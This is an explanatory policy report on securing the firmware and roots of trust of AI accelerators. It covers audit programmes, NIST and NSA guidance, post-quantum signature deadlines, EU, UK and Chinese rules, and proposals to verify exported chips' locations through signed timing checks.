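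In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines its eighth-generation TPU with AMD's EPYC CPUs to offer confidential computing to cloud customers. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the system will check each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. At the time, Google's documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines, and Google had not published important security details.

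Some customers will be able to put the 8tx in their own buildings, which makes physical attacks on the host CPU, such as TEE.fail, a greater concern. A model developer who sends weights to such a site would need to know whether Google has added any protection against these attacks.

### Outside reviews of secret firmware

Most firmware in an AI server will stay secret for now, so a buyer needs other evidence that it is sound. Large cloud companies have long paid for security audits of the components they buy, but Microsoft explains that the results usually went only to the company that arranged the audit. A supplier with five large customers might go through five similar audits, and a small customer would see none of the results.

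In 2023 Microsoft and Google joined the Open Compute Project in launching the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or SAFE. Under SAFE, a supplier gives its firmware source code to an approved laboratory for review. IOActive (2026), which carries out these reviews, says the laboratory writes a confidential full report for the supplier and a short, digitally signed one for publication. The standard format for the short report includes the hash of the reviewed firmware and a list of problems with severity scores. A buyer can compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation report to check whether the device is running the version the laboratory examined.

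The Open Compute Project wants reviews to continue as suppliers release updates. This is necessary because each review applies to one version, and a fix can introduce a new flaw. Supermicro's incomplete patches show that a supplier can believe for a long time that it has solved a problem when it hasn't.

There is no widely quoted total for the number of public SAFE reports. The known examples cover quite different things:

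- NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware, and the short report is public.
- IOActive published a report on threat modelling for a storage drive from SK hynix. Threat modelling works out how someone might attack a product, which is not the same as searching all its code for mistakes.
- PUFsecurity's circuits for storing keys and generating secrets passed a review of their resistance to physical attack in 2026.

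These reviews show that the programme works for components, but none covers the firmware of a complete AI accelerator. They also give a buyer much less detail than the supplier receives. SAFE originally had no list of features that a secure product should have. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes the requirements that the Open Compute Project published in January 2026 to fill this gap. The requirements vary by device type.

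### What published source can and can't prove

Publishing a design is most useful for catching honest mistakes. If AMD had published its microcode check, a cryptographer would probably have noticed that AES-CMAC was the wrong function, possibly before AMD sold millions of chips. Caliptra's specification describes the weakness in how version 1.0 requested its identity certificates. Attackers can read published source code too, but Google follows the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

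Open firmware also makes attestation more informative. An owner can compile the public source and compare the compiled file's hash with the measurement the chip reports, provided the build process always produces the same file.

The circuits can't be compared this way, because a finished chip has no hash. Design software turns the source into a layout, and a foundry turns the layout into silicon, so somebody could make a change at either stage. Attestation doesn't help, because an altered chip could report the measurements of a genuine one. An owner could grind down a sample chip and photograph its layers, but this destroys the sample, requires the maker's private layout for comparison, and leaves the other chips unexamined.

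Laboratory tests of real chips are a partial answer. For its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC opened OpenTitan chips with acid and precision milling, fired lasers at the circuits to cause errors, and measured signals that might reveal keys. It tested both early samples and production chips, and other laboratories can repeat the work with public test software. However, Fraunhofer AISEC did the work with Google and lowRISC, and its summary doesn't give results for each component. The tests were designed to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, not a hidden circuit that responds only to a secret signal.

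Sharing a design also means that a serious flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM could affect chips from several competing makers at once, and none of the makers could change the ROM in chips already sold. More people will have looked for such a flaw than for one in a single company's design, but it would affect far more machines.

### What AI developers ask for and use

In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which listed six security measures it wanted the industry to develop. The first was trusted computing for AI accelerators. OpenAI wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity and to attest that it was genuine. A developer could then encrypt model weights for particular GPUs, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached one.

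Current hardware meets part of this request. NVIDIA's GPUs have identities and can attest their firmware, but the weights normally reach them through a virtual machine on the CPU, so the developer has to trust the CPU as well. OpenAI does not appear to have published which of these features its data centres use.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs released a paper on confidential inference, which means running a trained model so that the machine's operator can't see the weights or the user's data. The paper covers accelerators with built-in confidential computing, as well as those without it, where a protected program on the CPU would control all access to the accelerator. The second method would suit older chips, but it leaves data exposed if someone can attack the accelerator directly. Anthropic presented the paper as research, not as a description of a working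 service. In May 2025, it reported using more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Microsoft has rented out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs since 2024. Its newest plan, described in Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*, is an open specification for a security module inside each server, so that cryptographic keys never have to leave certified hardware. Most servers fetch keys over a network from a separate hardware security module or keep them in ordinary memory. The three companies aimed to release a first draft in October 2026, with version 1.0 to follow.

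Google and AMD are working on a specification that would let data-centre operators and their customers install their own identity certificates in a device. An operator could then rely less on the certificate from the factory. Early users can install certificates with vendor-specific messages, and the Open Compute Project hopes to add the method to the next version of SPDM.

Amazon's servers use Nitro, a family of cards and chips Amazon designed to check the server's firmware and handle management tasks. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap in Amazon's claim that its staff cannot read customers' data on these servers. In 2024 Amazon said it planned to extend Nitro's encrypted connections to its Trainium2 accelerators and to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Amazon does not appear to have published a specification of how Trainium checks its own firmware.

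In April 2025, Meta described Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries in confidential virtual machines, with GPUs in confidential mode. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a public review of the summary service from the same year. Apple runs part of a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in Google's data centres. Google Cloud says the machines there combine Titan chips with Intel's TDX and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, so their security depends on three companies' roots of trust.

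The services from Google, Meta and Apple run trained models on users' private data. The companies had a commercial reason to document these services, because they want users to trust them with messages and photographs. No leading developer appears to have published a comparable account of the firmware protections in its training clusters, although those clusters hold the weights that a foreign state would most want to steal.

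## What do governments require?

Few government rules yet specify how makers of AI accelerators must protect their firmware. Most official documents on the subject are voluntary, and the binding ones mainly cover government purchases. Two binding rules could still significantly affect accelerator makers. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography unless the National Security Agency (NSA) allows an exception. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security duties on makers of most digital products sold in the EU.

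### Protect, detect and recover

Server makers often advertise that their products follow NIST Special Publication 800-193, a set of firmware guidelines that Regenscheid drafted in 2017 and NIST finalised in 2018. According to NIST, the guidelines describe ways to protect a platform's firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them.

Suppose malware tries to overwrite part of a BMC's firmware. Protection should block the write, because the BMC accepts only signed updates. If the malware gets past that defence, detection should find the change at the next start, before the altered code runs. Recovery then restores a clean copy from memory that the malware couldn't reach.

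Secure boot alone doesn't provide recovery. A device that halts at a bad signature is out of service, which may be all the attacker wanted. The guidelines therefore call a platform "resilient" only if it can block, detect and repair changes. A platform that only blocks changes is "protected", and one that only detects and repairs them is "recoverable".

In principle, the guidelines cover AI accelerators. *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, an online guide, explains that they apply to the firmware of individual devices as well as the code that starts the host. But they are voluntary. Regenscheid offers them to manufacturers as design guidance and to buyers as a basis for procurement, so a maker has to follow them only if a customer's contract requires it. NIST doesn't certify products against them. A maker can include all three functions and still get the signature check wrong, as Supermicro did.

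NIST has since published guidance that applies more directly to AI data centres. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Special Publication 800-234, from May 2026, adapts 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computers that support AI work. This is also guidance, which operators can use to decide how to apply NIST's existing controls.

### NSA's guidance on custom chips

Signed firmware is little help if someone has tampered with the circuit that checks the signature. On 25 August 2026, the NSA published two reports about attackers who alter application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular job. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the first report sorts the threats into 18 categories, including tampering with the chip's design requirements, the designers' computers, their design software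 and the circuit blocks they license from other companies.

The second report recommends protections for Level of Assurance 1, the lowest of three levels. This level is for chips whose failure would noticeably reduce a government capability but leave essential capabilities working. According to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026), a group of defence laboratories outlined the levels in 2022, and NSA plans a report on each.

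Jamison and Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, say the reports rate a threat by the access an attacker needs, the difficulty of the technology, the cost, the value of the result and how well the attacker can choose a target. A spy at a design-software company, for instance, would score well on access but badly on targeting, because the spy couldn't choose which chip ends up in a missile.

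The reports offer a choice of protections but don't require any. The binding rule behind them is an instruction from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The instruction requires the department's programmes to use accredited suppliers for custom chips unless they request a waiver. Rambus explains that accredited suppliers aren't always available, and that the new reports are meant for the stages of design and manufacture that these suppliers don't cover.

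Hardly any of this applies to the accelerators that AI companies use. The supplier rule concerns chips designed or adapted for military use, so it doesn't cover a standard NVIDIA GPU. The reports exclude firmware and mainly address packages with a single piece of silicon, while leading accelerators combine processors and stacked memory in one package. A company designing an accelerator could still use the reports to keep a hidden circuit out of the chip's root of trust.

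NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (IR 8615, 2026) addresses AI hardware but creates no duties. It only records the views of people from industry, universities and government at a January 2026 workshop. They wanted common standards, including guidance for AI hardware, and ways to trace a chip from design to disposal. They also wanted better testing, more trained staff, and supply-chain security backed by economic incentives.

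### Why firmware signatures are urgent

The most demanding US rules concern a future threat from quantum computers. The public key in an RSA signature scheme contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can calculate the secret signing key. Finding them is easy for a small product such as 3,233, which equals 53 × 61. For the 3,072-bit numbers that NVIDIA uses, it would take ordinary computers far too long by any published method, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writes that no such machine is known to exist but that one may appear in the coming decade.

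An attacker with this machine could read the public key that the driver sends to the GPU at each start, calculate the matching secret key and sign malicious firmware. Keeping the secret key in a hardware security module wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need to steal anything from NVIDIA.

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later". The better-known danger is that a spy will record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only against machines still running when the quantum computer arrives, and most software vendors can switch to a new algorithm before then by sending out an update.

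A boot ROM can't receive that update. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) warns that the algorithm for checking firmware is often "locked in for the life of a system". Suppose a designer finishes a boot ROM in 2026, the chip goes on sale in 2028 and its owner uses it until 2035. If the ROM can check only RSA signatures, the chip depends on RSA until 2035. Burning a new key hash into the fuses doesn't help, because the new key would also have to be an RSA key.

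It is also not enough for the ROM to check a small loader with RSA and for the loader to check everything else with a newer algorithm, because an attacker who can forge RSA signatures would replace the loader. A separate security chip on the board that uses a newer algorithm could protect the flash memory from a remote attacker, but not from someone able to remove the chip.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published which signature algorithms the earliest boot code in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs supports, so outsiders can't tell whether an update could make the whole boot sequence quantum-resistant. The risk is smaller for an AI company that replaces its accelerators every five years than for a ministry that keeps equipment for twenty.

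Attestation has the same weakness, because a quantum computer could also forge the certificates that identify a genuine chip. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) explains why a partial changeover helps encryption much more than it helps identity. If 99% of the devices on a network can use quantum-resistant encryption, both ends of a connection can use it about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). But if the network still accepts old certificates from the other 1%, an attacker can forge one and get in. An operator has to stop accepting all old certificates before identity checks are safe.

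### The American deadlines

NSA sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems, which include classified networks, weapons and most other systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies run. Its list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), binds the owners and operators of these systems. A vendor that ignores the list will lose them as customers. NSA says it isn't dictating algorithms to anyone else.

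Civilian agencies have their own deadlines under White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June 2026.

| Date | Requirement | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Evaluators refuse products that don't fully comply with CNSA 2.0 | Vendors seeking US security evaluation |
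| 31 December 2030 | Equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 must go | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Quantum-resistant methods for agreeing encryption keys | Civilian agencies' most important systems |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 algorithms become mandatory | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Quantum-resistant signatures | Civilian agencies' most important systems |

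NSA originally wanted firmware signing to move to post-quantum algorithms sooner than most other uses. Vendors were to begin at once and prefer the new algorithms by 2025, according to Entrust's *NSA announces new Post-Quantum resistant algorithm Suite 2.0 and Transition Timetable* (2022), and to use them exclusively by 2030, according to trackr.live's *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026* (2026). The trackr.live author says most of the systems they assessed in 2026 were behind. NSA can allow exceptions to its dates.

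The 2028 date comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees security evaluations of commercial products for national security use. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* explains that NIAP will keep accepting products with the older CNSA 1.0 algorithms during 2027, but will give compliant products priority. For that year, the rule for buyers will therefore be stricter than the rule for evaluators. NIAP's requirements differ by product type, but Stern says that all the ones NSA is rewriting will require at least a quantum-resistant way to install updates.

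An accelerator in a classified data centre is part of a national security system, so the 2027 rule should apply to it. Stern wants all new hardware to be at least upgradable to full quantum resistance, and notes that this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust. A GPU with an RSA-only boot ROM would not meet that standard. NSA does not appear to have said publicly how it will treat such GPUs, and no NIAP requirements specific to AI accelerators are widely known. Exceptions seem likely because the armed forces have few other accelerators to buy.

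The executive order moves the federal deadline for encryption in the most important civilian systems from 2035 to 2030. Signatures, including firmware signing, have until the end of 2031. In his memorandum on how civilian agencies must carry out the order, Vought gives the remaining systems until 2035. He also says that agencies must move device attestation to the new algorithms and should prioritise replacing systems that can't support them.

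The order could also affect private companies. It gives the government until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, including the quantum-resistant ones, by the end of 2030. The proposed rule wouldn't bind anyone until the government finalizes it, and an AI company with no federal contracts could still use RSA.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

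CNSA 2.0 lets firmware vendors choose among three signature algorithms. ML-DSA-87 is for general use, while LMS and XMSS are only for signing software and firmware. The security of ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of LMS and XMSS relies only on hash functions.

| Algorithm | Signature size | Resists known quantum attacks? | Must the signer track used keys? |
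|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes | No | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | Yes | No |
| LMS (SHA-256/192) | About 1,500 to 1,740 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| XMSS (SHA-256/192) | About 1,490 to 1,730 bytes | Yes | Yes |

The sizes for LMS and XMSS are for common settings. The smaller size is for a public key that supports 1,024 signatures, and the larger is for one that supports about a million. Doubling the number of signatures adds one 24-byte hash to each signature.

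When firmware moves from RSA to ML-DSA signatures, the small processor that runs the boot ROM must have enough working memory for the new calculation, and message formats designed around RSA have to change. Size is seldom the main difficulty. An ML-DSA-87 signature is twelve times as long as an RSA-3072 one, but it adds less than 0.05% to a ten-megabyte file. The chip also needs little extra fuse space, since it can store a hash of the public key.

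Tracking used keys is harder. LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys under one public key, and each one-time key can safely sign only one file. A simplified example shows how a one-time key works. The signer picks two secret numbers, A and B, and hashes each 15 times in a row. The two results are the public key. To sign the number 9, the signer publishes A hashed 9 times and B hashed 6 times, because 15 − 9 = 6. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the first value 6 more times and the second 9 more times, then comparing the results with the public key. An attacker forging a signature on 10 can hash the first value once more, but also needs B hashed 5 times, and nobody can work backwards from the sixth hash to the fifth.

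If the signer then uses the same key to sign 12, it publishes A hashed 12 times and B hashed 3 times. The attacker can now compute A from step 9 onwards and B from step 3 onwards. That includes A at step 10 and B at step 5, so the attacker can forge a signature on 10, and can forge one on 11 the same way.

A vendor could reuse a one-time key by accident. Suppose its hardware security module fails after signing a release with key 57, and staff restore a backup from the day before. The backup lists key 57 as unused, so the restored module signs the next release with it. The accelerators can't detect the error, because both signatures are valid and the accelerators keep no record of which keys were used before. NSA therefore recommends that vendors sign and keep count of used keys in hardware, and says that their backup procedures must prevent reuse. It will not grant waivers from the hardware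 requirement to signers that are themselves national security systems.

A vendor can also run out of keys. One that signs firmware for eight products twice a month uses 192 one-time keys a year, so a set of 1,024 lasts a little over five years. ML-DSA avoids both problems, and NSA suggests it for vendors that sign very often or from several sites. But NSA told vendors in 2024 to start using LMS or XMSS for firmware instead of waiting, because tested versions were already on sale and new chips take years to design.

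SLH-DSA, another hash-based algorithm, needs no tracking, but its signatures are much longer, from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, and signing is slower. Vought lists it for civilian agencies as a fallback that doesn't depend on lattices. NSA does not approve it for any use in national security systems, so a chip maker that wants to sell to both can't rely on it alone.

Designers can also require two signatures made with different algorithms, so that an attacker has to break both. Caliptra, the shared root-of-trust design, supports quantum-resistant signatures alongside conventional ones. NSA is wary of combining them because this complicates the code, and it says security products fail more often through bad implementation than through weak mathematics. The faulty signature checks at Supermicro and AMD mostly support NSA's view, since neither involved a mathematical breakthrough. But designers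 can't change the algorithm in a boot ROM later, so a second signature is more attractive there than in ordinary software.

### The discoveries of late 2026

Two sets of discoveries by AI companies made that choice more pressing in late 2026. They are easy to confuse because they became public in the same week.

The first set, which Anthropic published on 30 November, concerns lattices. Its main result is a method that could let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had expected. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) found that the method does not break ML-DSA or ML-KEM, the related standard for agreeing encryption keys, but the group, a panel of cryptographers, expects the attack to improve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports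 that NIST said on 3 December it remained confident in its standards, while Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

The second set is unpublished and concerns cryptography in use today. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces an NSA release that accompanied the agency's advisory at the start of December. The release says AI companies have told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto links the advisory to Anthropic's lattice papers, but The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the two are separate.

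Officials have not named the affected systems, but they say there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Their advice to move to quantum-resistant algorithms suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods those algorithms replace, but nobody has confirmed this. No public evidence shows that the findings include a way to forge RSA-3072 signatures on an ordinary computer. If they did, attackers could target accelerators already in use without waiting for a quantum computer.

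NSA's advisory gives special attention to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. NSA tells operators of national security systems to list the methods their equipment uses to check firmware, put quantum-resistant roots of trust near the top of their purchasing requirements, and plan to replace hardware where necessary. The advisory came out about a month before the existing 1 January deadline and does not create a new one.

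The unpublished findings give chip designers a reason to leave older algorithms quickly, but the published ones are a reason not to depend entirely on ML-DSA. LMS and XMSS avoid that risk because they don't rely on lattices. A breakthrough against SHA-256 would threaten them, but hash functions are simpler than lattice schemes and cryptographers have studied them for longer. A hash-based signature therefore looks like the safer choice for a check fixed in silicon, provided the vendor can keep a reliable count of used keys.

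### US procurement law

The US defence budget law for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, may lead to broader requirements than the rules on quantum resistance. Section 1513 requires the Department of War to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The protections are supposed to match the risk, with the strongest for highly capable systems that foreign states would most like to steal. The law also requires the department to build on NIST's existing guidance and to put the requirements into its contracts.

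This section binds the department now but will bind AI companies only through those contracts. No final contracting rule under it is widely known. The law defines covered AI mainly as software and model weights, so it doesn't clearly cover a GPU's boot ROM. But a framework that adequately addressed counterfeit parts and tampering would probably have to include the accelerators that run the models. A company that rented its computing would then need evidence about firmware from its cloud provider, which would need it from the chip maker.

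An older law restricts where chips come from. From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the defence law for 2023 will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. This could affect an AI server with NVIDIA GPUs if its memory or storage drives contain those chips. The law doesn't require other suppliers to sign their firmware or prove what a chip has loaded. Bills on location verification for exported chips concern where a chip is, not whether its firmware is genuine.

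### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products sold to private buyers as well as governments, so it reaches much further than the US rules. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This duty includes products they sold before the law took effect.

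The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of a product, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its programs and settings from unauthorised changes, and provide security updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products on the market by 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

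The act doesn't specify secure boot or a particular signature algorithm. A maker could argue for other ways of protecting firmware, but it would be hard to justify an accelerator that accepted unsigned code. The duty to fix vulnerabilities is a problem for a root of trust in read-only memory. If a maker can't repair a serious flaw there, authorities could order it to withdraw or recall the product.

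Some types of chip face stricter checks before sale:

| Category | Chips it includes | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Processors, microcontrollers, ASICs and configurable chips with security-related functions | The maker, if it fully follows an approved standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
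| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements and similar devices | A certification body if the European Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

The act has no category for GPUs or AI accelerators. It classifies a product by its core function, and containing an important component doesn't by itself make a product "important". NVIDIA could therefore argue that a GPU's core function is arithmetic and that its root of trust is only a component. A regulator might reply that a GPU sold for confidential computing is a processor with security functions. The separate root-of-trust chip on many GPU boards fits the first category more clearly, because its whole purpose is to check firmware.

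An accelerator outside these categories must still meet the general duties if its maker sells it in the EU. The act covers only products supplied to the market, so it appears to exclude chips that a cloud company designs for its own data centres and never sells, such as most of Google's TPUs. It also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent law for data-centre hardware. Its product-security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, cover only consumer devices. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require makers to say how long they will provide updates.

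The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, instead regulates the operators of important services. It extends existing network-security rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Almost any large AI data centre would exceed these thresholds. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and its duties cover risk management in general. An operator might have to show that it had considered malicious BMC firmware, but a chip maker would come under the rules only if the government designated it a critical supplier.

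The UK's other measures are voluntary. A government code of practice from January 2025 recommends that AI developers secure their supply chains and infrastructure. In March 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to plan their move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2028, finish the most important parts by 2031 and complete it by 2035. After the discoveries of late 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged those with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but called for a "measured approach" from most others (Otto quotes the statement). British companies that sell hardware in the EU will still have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act.

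### China

China has written roots of trust into its general security rules. Its Cybersecurity Law requires organisations that run networks to protect them according to a scale of levels, and a national standard has set out the technical requirements since December 2019. At each of the first four levels, the standard describes "trusted verification", in which a device uses a root of trust to check its boot code and system programs and raises an alarm if they have changed. The second level adds checks of important settings and applications. The third adds checks at key moments while applications run, and the fourth extends these to every step.

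The law is binding, but using a root of trust in this way is optional under the standard, which uses "may" for it and "shall" for most other items. Inspectors can still consider the feature when they score a system. The standard refers to computing devices in general and does not single out AI accelerators.

Chinese designs for trusted computing also differ from Western ones. China has its own security chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which has much the same functions as a TPM but uses Chinese encryption, hash and signature algorithms. Chinese researchers also promote a design in which a separate protected system monitors the main one after startup. In principle, this could catch some changes to running code that secure boot misses, but the monitor would need extensive access to the machine and would be an attractive target for attackers.

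Procurement rules have a more direct effect on AI chips. Since September 2021, operators of critical infrastructure have had to prioritize "secure and trustworthy" products and submit for review any purchases that might affect national security. In May 2023 regulators announced, without publishing technical evidence, that the US memory maker Micron had failed such a review, and they told these operators to stop buying its products.

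Government bodies face tighter limits. In December 2023 a state testing centre published its first list of approved processors and operating systems, all from Chinese suppliers. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that new purchasing guidelines were steering agencies away from Intel and AMD. A place on the list is weak evidence about a chip's firmware, because the testing centre considers not only security but also a supplier's control over its own technology and its ability to maintain supply.

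AI accelerators came under similar restrictions in 2025. In November, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that an official procurement list now included accelerators from Huawei and Cambricon. China did not publish the order on data centres, so its exact scope is uncertain. Chinese officials have separately questioned NVIDIA about suspected backdoors, but a ban on foreign chips doesn't depend on finding one. Such a ban protects China from firmware that a US company controls, but leaves Chinese operators relying on the signing keys of Huawei or Cambricon.

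## Should the same mechanisms be used to track or restrict chips?

A company that holds an accelerator's signing keys keeps some control over the chip after selling it. NVIDIA could sign firmware that reported a GPU's location, slowed certain kinds of work or prevented it from starting without a licence, and the GPU would accept it just as it would a security fix. If an owner removed the new function, the firmware would no longer have a valid signature.

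NVIDIA has already restricted what buyers can do with a chip. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA limited mining to keep the cards available for gamers. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to stop owners from removing the limit. A month later NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some cards.

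An owner can refuse a firmware update by keeping an old driver, but will then miss later security fixes. Once an update is installed, rollback protection may prevent a return to the old firmware. Caliptra has an option to require the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, which would give the owner a veto, but no company has publicly named an AI accelerator on sale that offers this option.

A government can use the vendor's power by ordering the vendor to sign something. Some proposals would only require location verification, in which exported chips prove roughly where they are. Others would stop a chip from working.

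### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A chip can't prove its location just by reporting it. Data-centre GPUs have no satellite receiver, an owner could feed a false signal to one that did, and internet addresses are easy to disguise. The main alternative is to measure how quickly the chip answers a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
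2. The chip signs the nonce with a secret device key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. It calculates how far away the chip could be.

No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time, the greatest possible distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal, at 300 km per millisecond, travelled at most 3,000 km out and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark.

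Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply in 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a genuine reply over 1,500 km of straight cable would take about 15 milliseconds, not 10. Distance calculations should still use the vacuum speed, because a smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre. Using the higher speed makes checks near a border difficult. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border.

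The chip's calculation also takes time. If signing takes 40 milliseconds and the round trip takes 10, the total of 50 shows only that the chip is within 7,500 km of the landmark, which is almost useless. The landmark can subtract only the time that even the fastest possible signer is known to need. Designers could instead have the chip and the landmark agree on a secret first, then use it for a much quicker reply. The secret would have to stay inside the GPU, because an operator who could copy it from the host could give it to another computer near the landmark.

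Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks with NVIDIA's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Alphabet already uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft.

### What can defeat a location check

Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A busy network, an indirect cable route or an operator who holds back the reply can lengthen the round trip, but nothing can make it shorter than the time light needs to cover the distance both ways. The chip can't prepare its reply early because it can't sign the nonce until it receives it. The round trip between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

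Errors therefore mainly affect honest owners. A chip in Singapore may respond too slowly to prove it is there. The landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to establish the chip's maximum distance from the landmark.

A stolen device key defeats the check. Suppose a smuggler copies the key from a chip in Shanghai to an ordinary computer in Singapore. The computer signs each nonce and answers within a millisecond. The landmark correctly measures the distance to the key, but the chip is still in Shanghai. TEE.fail extracted a key used for attestation from an Intel server CPU, but no comparable theft from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU is publicly known. A smuggler would also have to repeat the theft for every chip.

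Smugglers can also keep their chips offline. A chip that does not report might be in China, but it might also have failed, be waiting in a warehouse or be running on an isolated network. Investigators would have to find out which. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, so location verification does not control who uses it.

### The Chip Security Act

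The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025. Huizenga's version originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work.

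A draft substitute from July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and gave Commerce more ways to meet the requirement, such as inspections. In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the annual defence bill.

| Version | Deadline for the main requirement | Reporting duty | Disabling chips |
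|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips |
| July 2025 draft | One year | The same duty, starting after a year | The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | Commerce may require a report when a check can't confirm that a chip is free from illegal diversion | The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing |

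A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, while geofencing stops it from working outside an approved area.

Under the first two versions of the bill, exporters did not have to report a chip just because it failed to respond. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would have made Commerce require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. This would have included chips that still did not respond, without explanation, after a reasonable time for repairs. The June amendment made this rule optional.

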